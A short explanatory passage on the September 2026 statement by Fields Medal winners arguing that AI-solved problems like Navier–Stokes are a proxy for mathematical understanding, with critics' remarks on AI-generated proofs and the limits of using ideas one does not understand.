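In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

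Some of the new proofs support this concern. Buckmaster called the first proof that Alpöge's AI produced "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he called one of their three papers "AI slop". Quanta Magazine reports that the two had wanted to write a more elegant version, but published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Defector adds that mathematicians develop new conjectures, and a sense of which methods are promising, while struggling with old problems. If machines do this work instead, it may produce fewer good questions.

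A correct proof may contain an idea that nobody has yet stated clearly, so compute could still supply new ideas despite this objection. But not understanding an idea limits how useful it is. Someone who wants a faster way to multiply matrices can use a method without knowing why it works, as drug designers do with AlphaFold's structures. Applying an idea to a different problem is harder without understanding it. The Navier–Stokes agents depended on a method that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had understood well enough to apply to several different equations and to explain in print.
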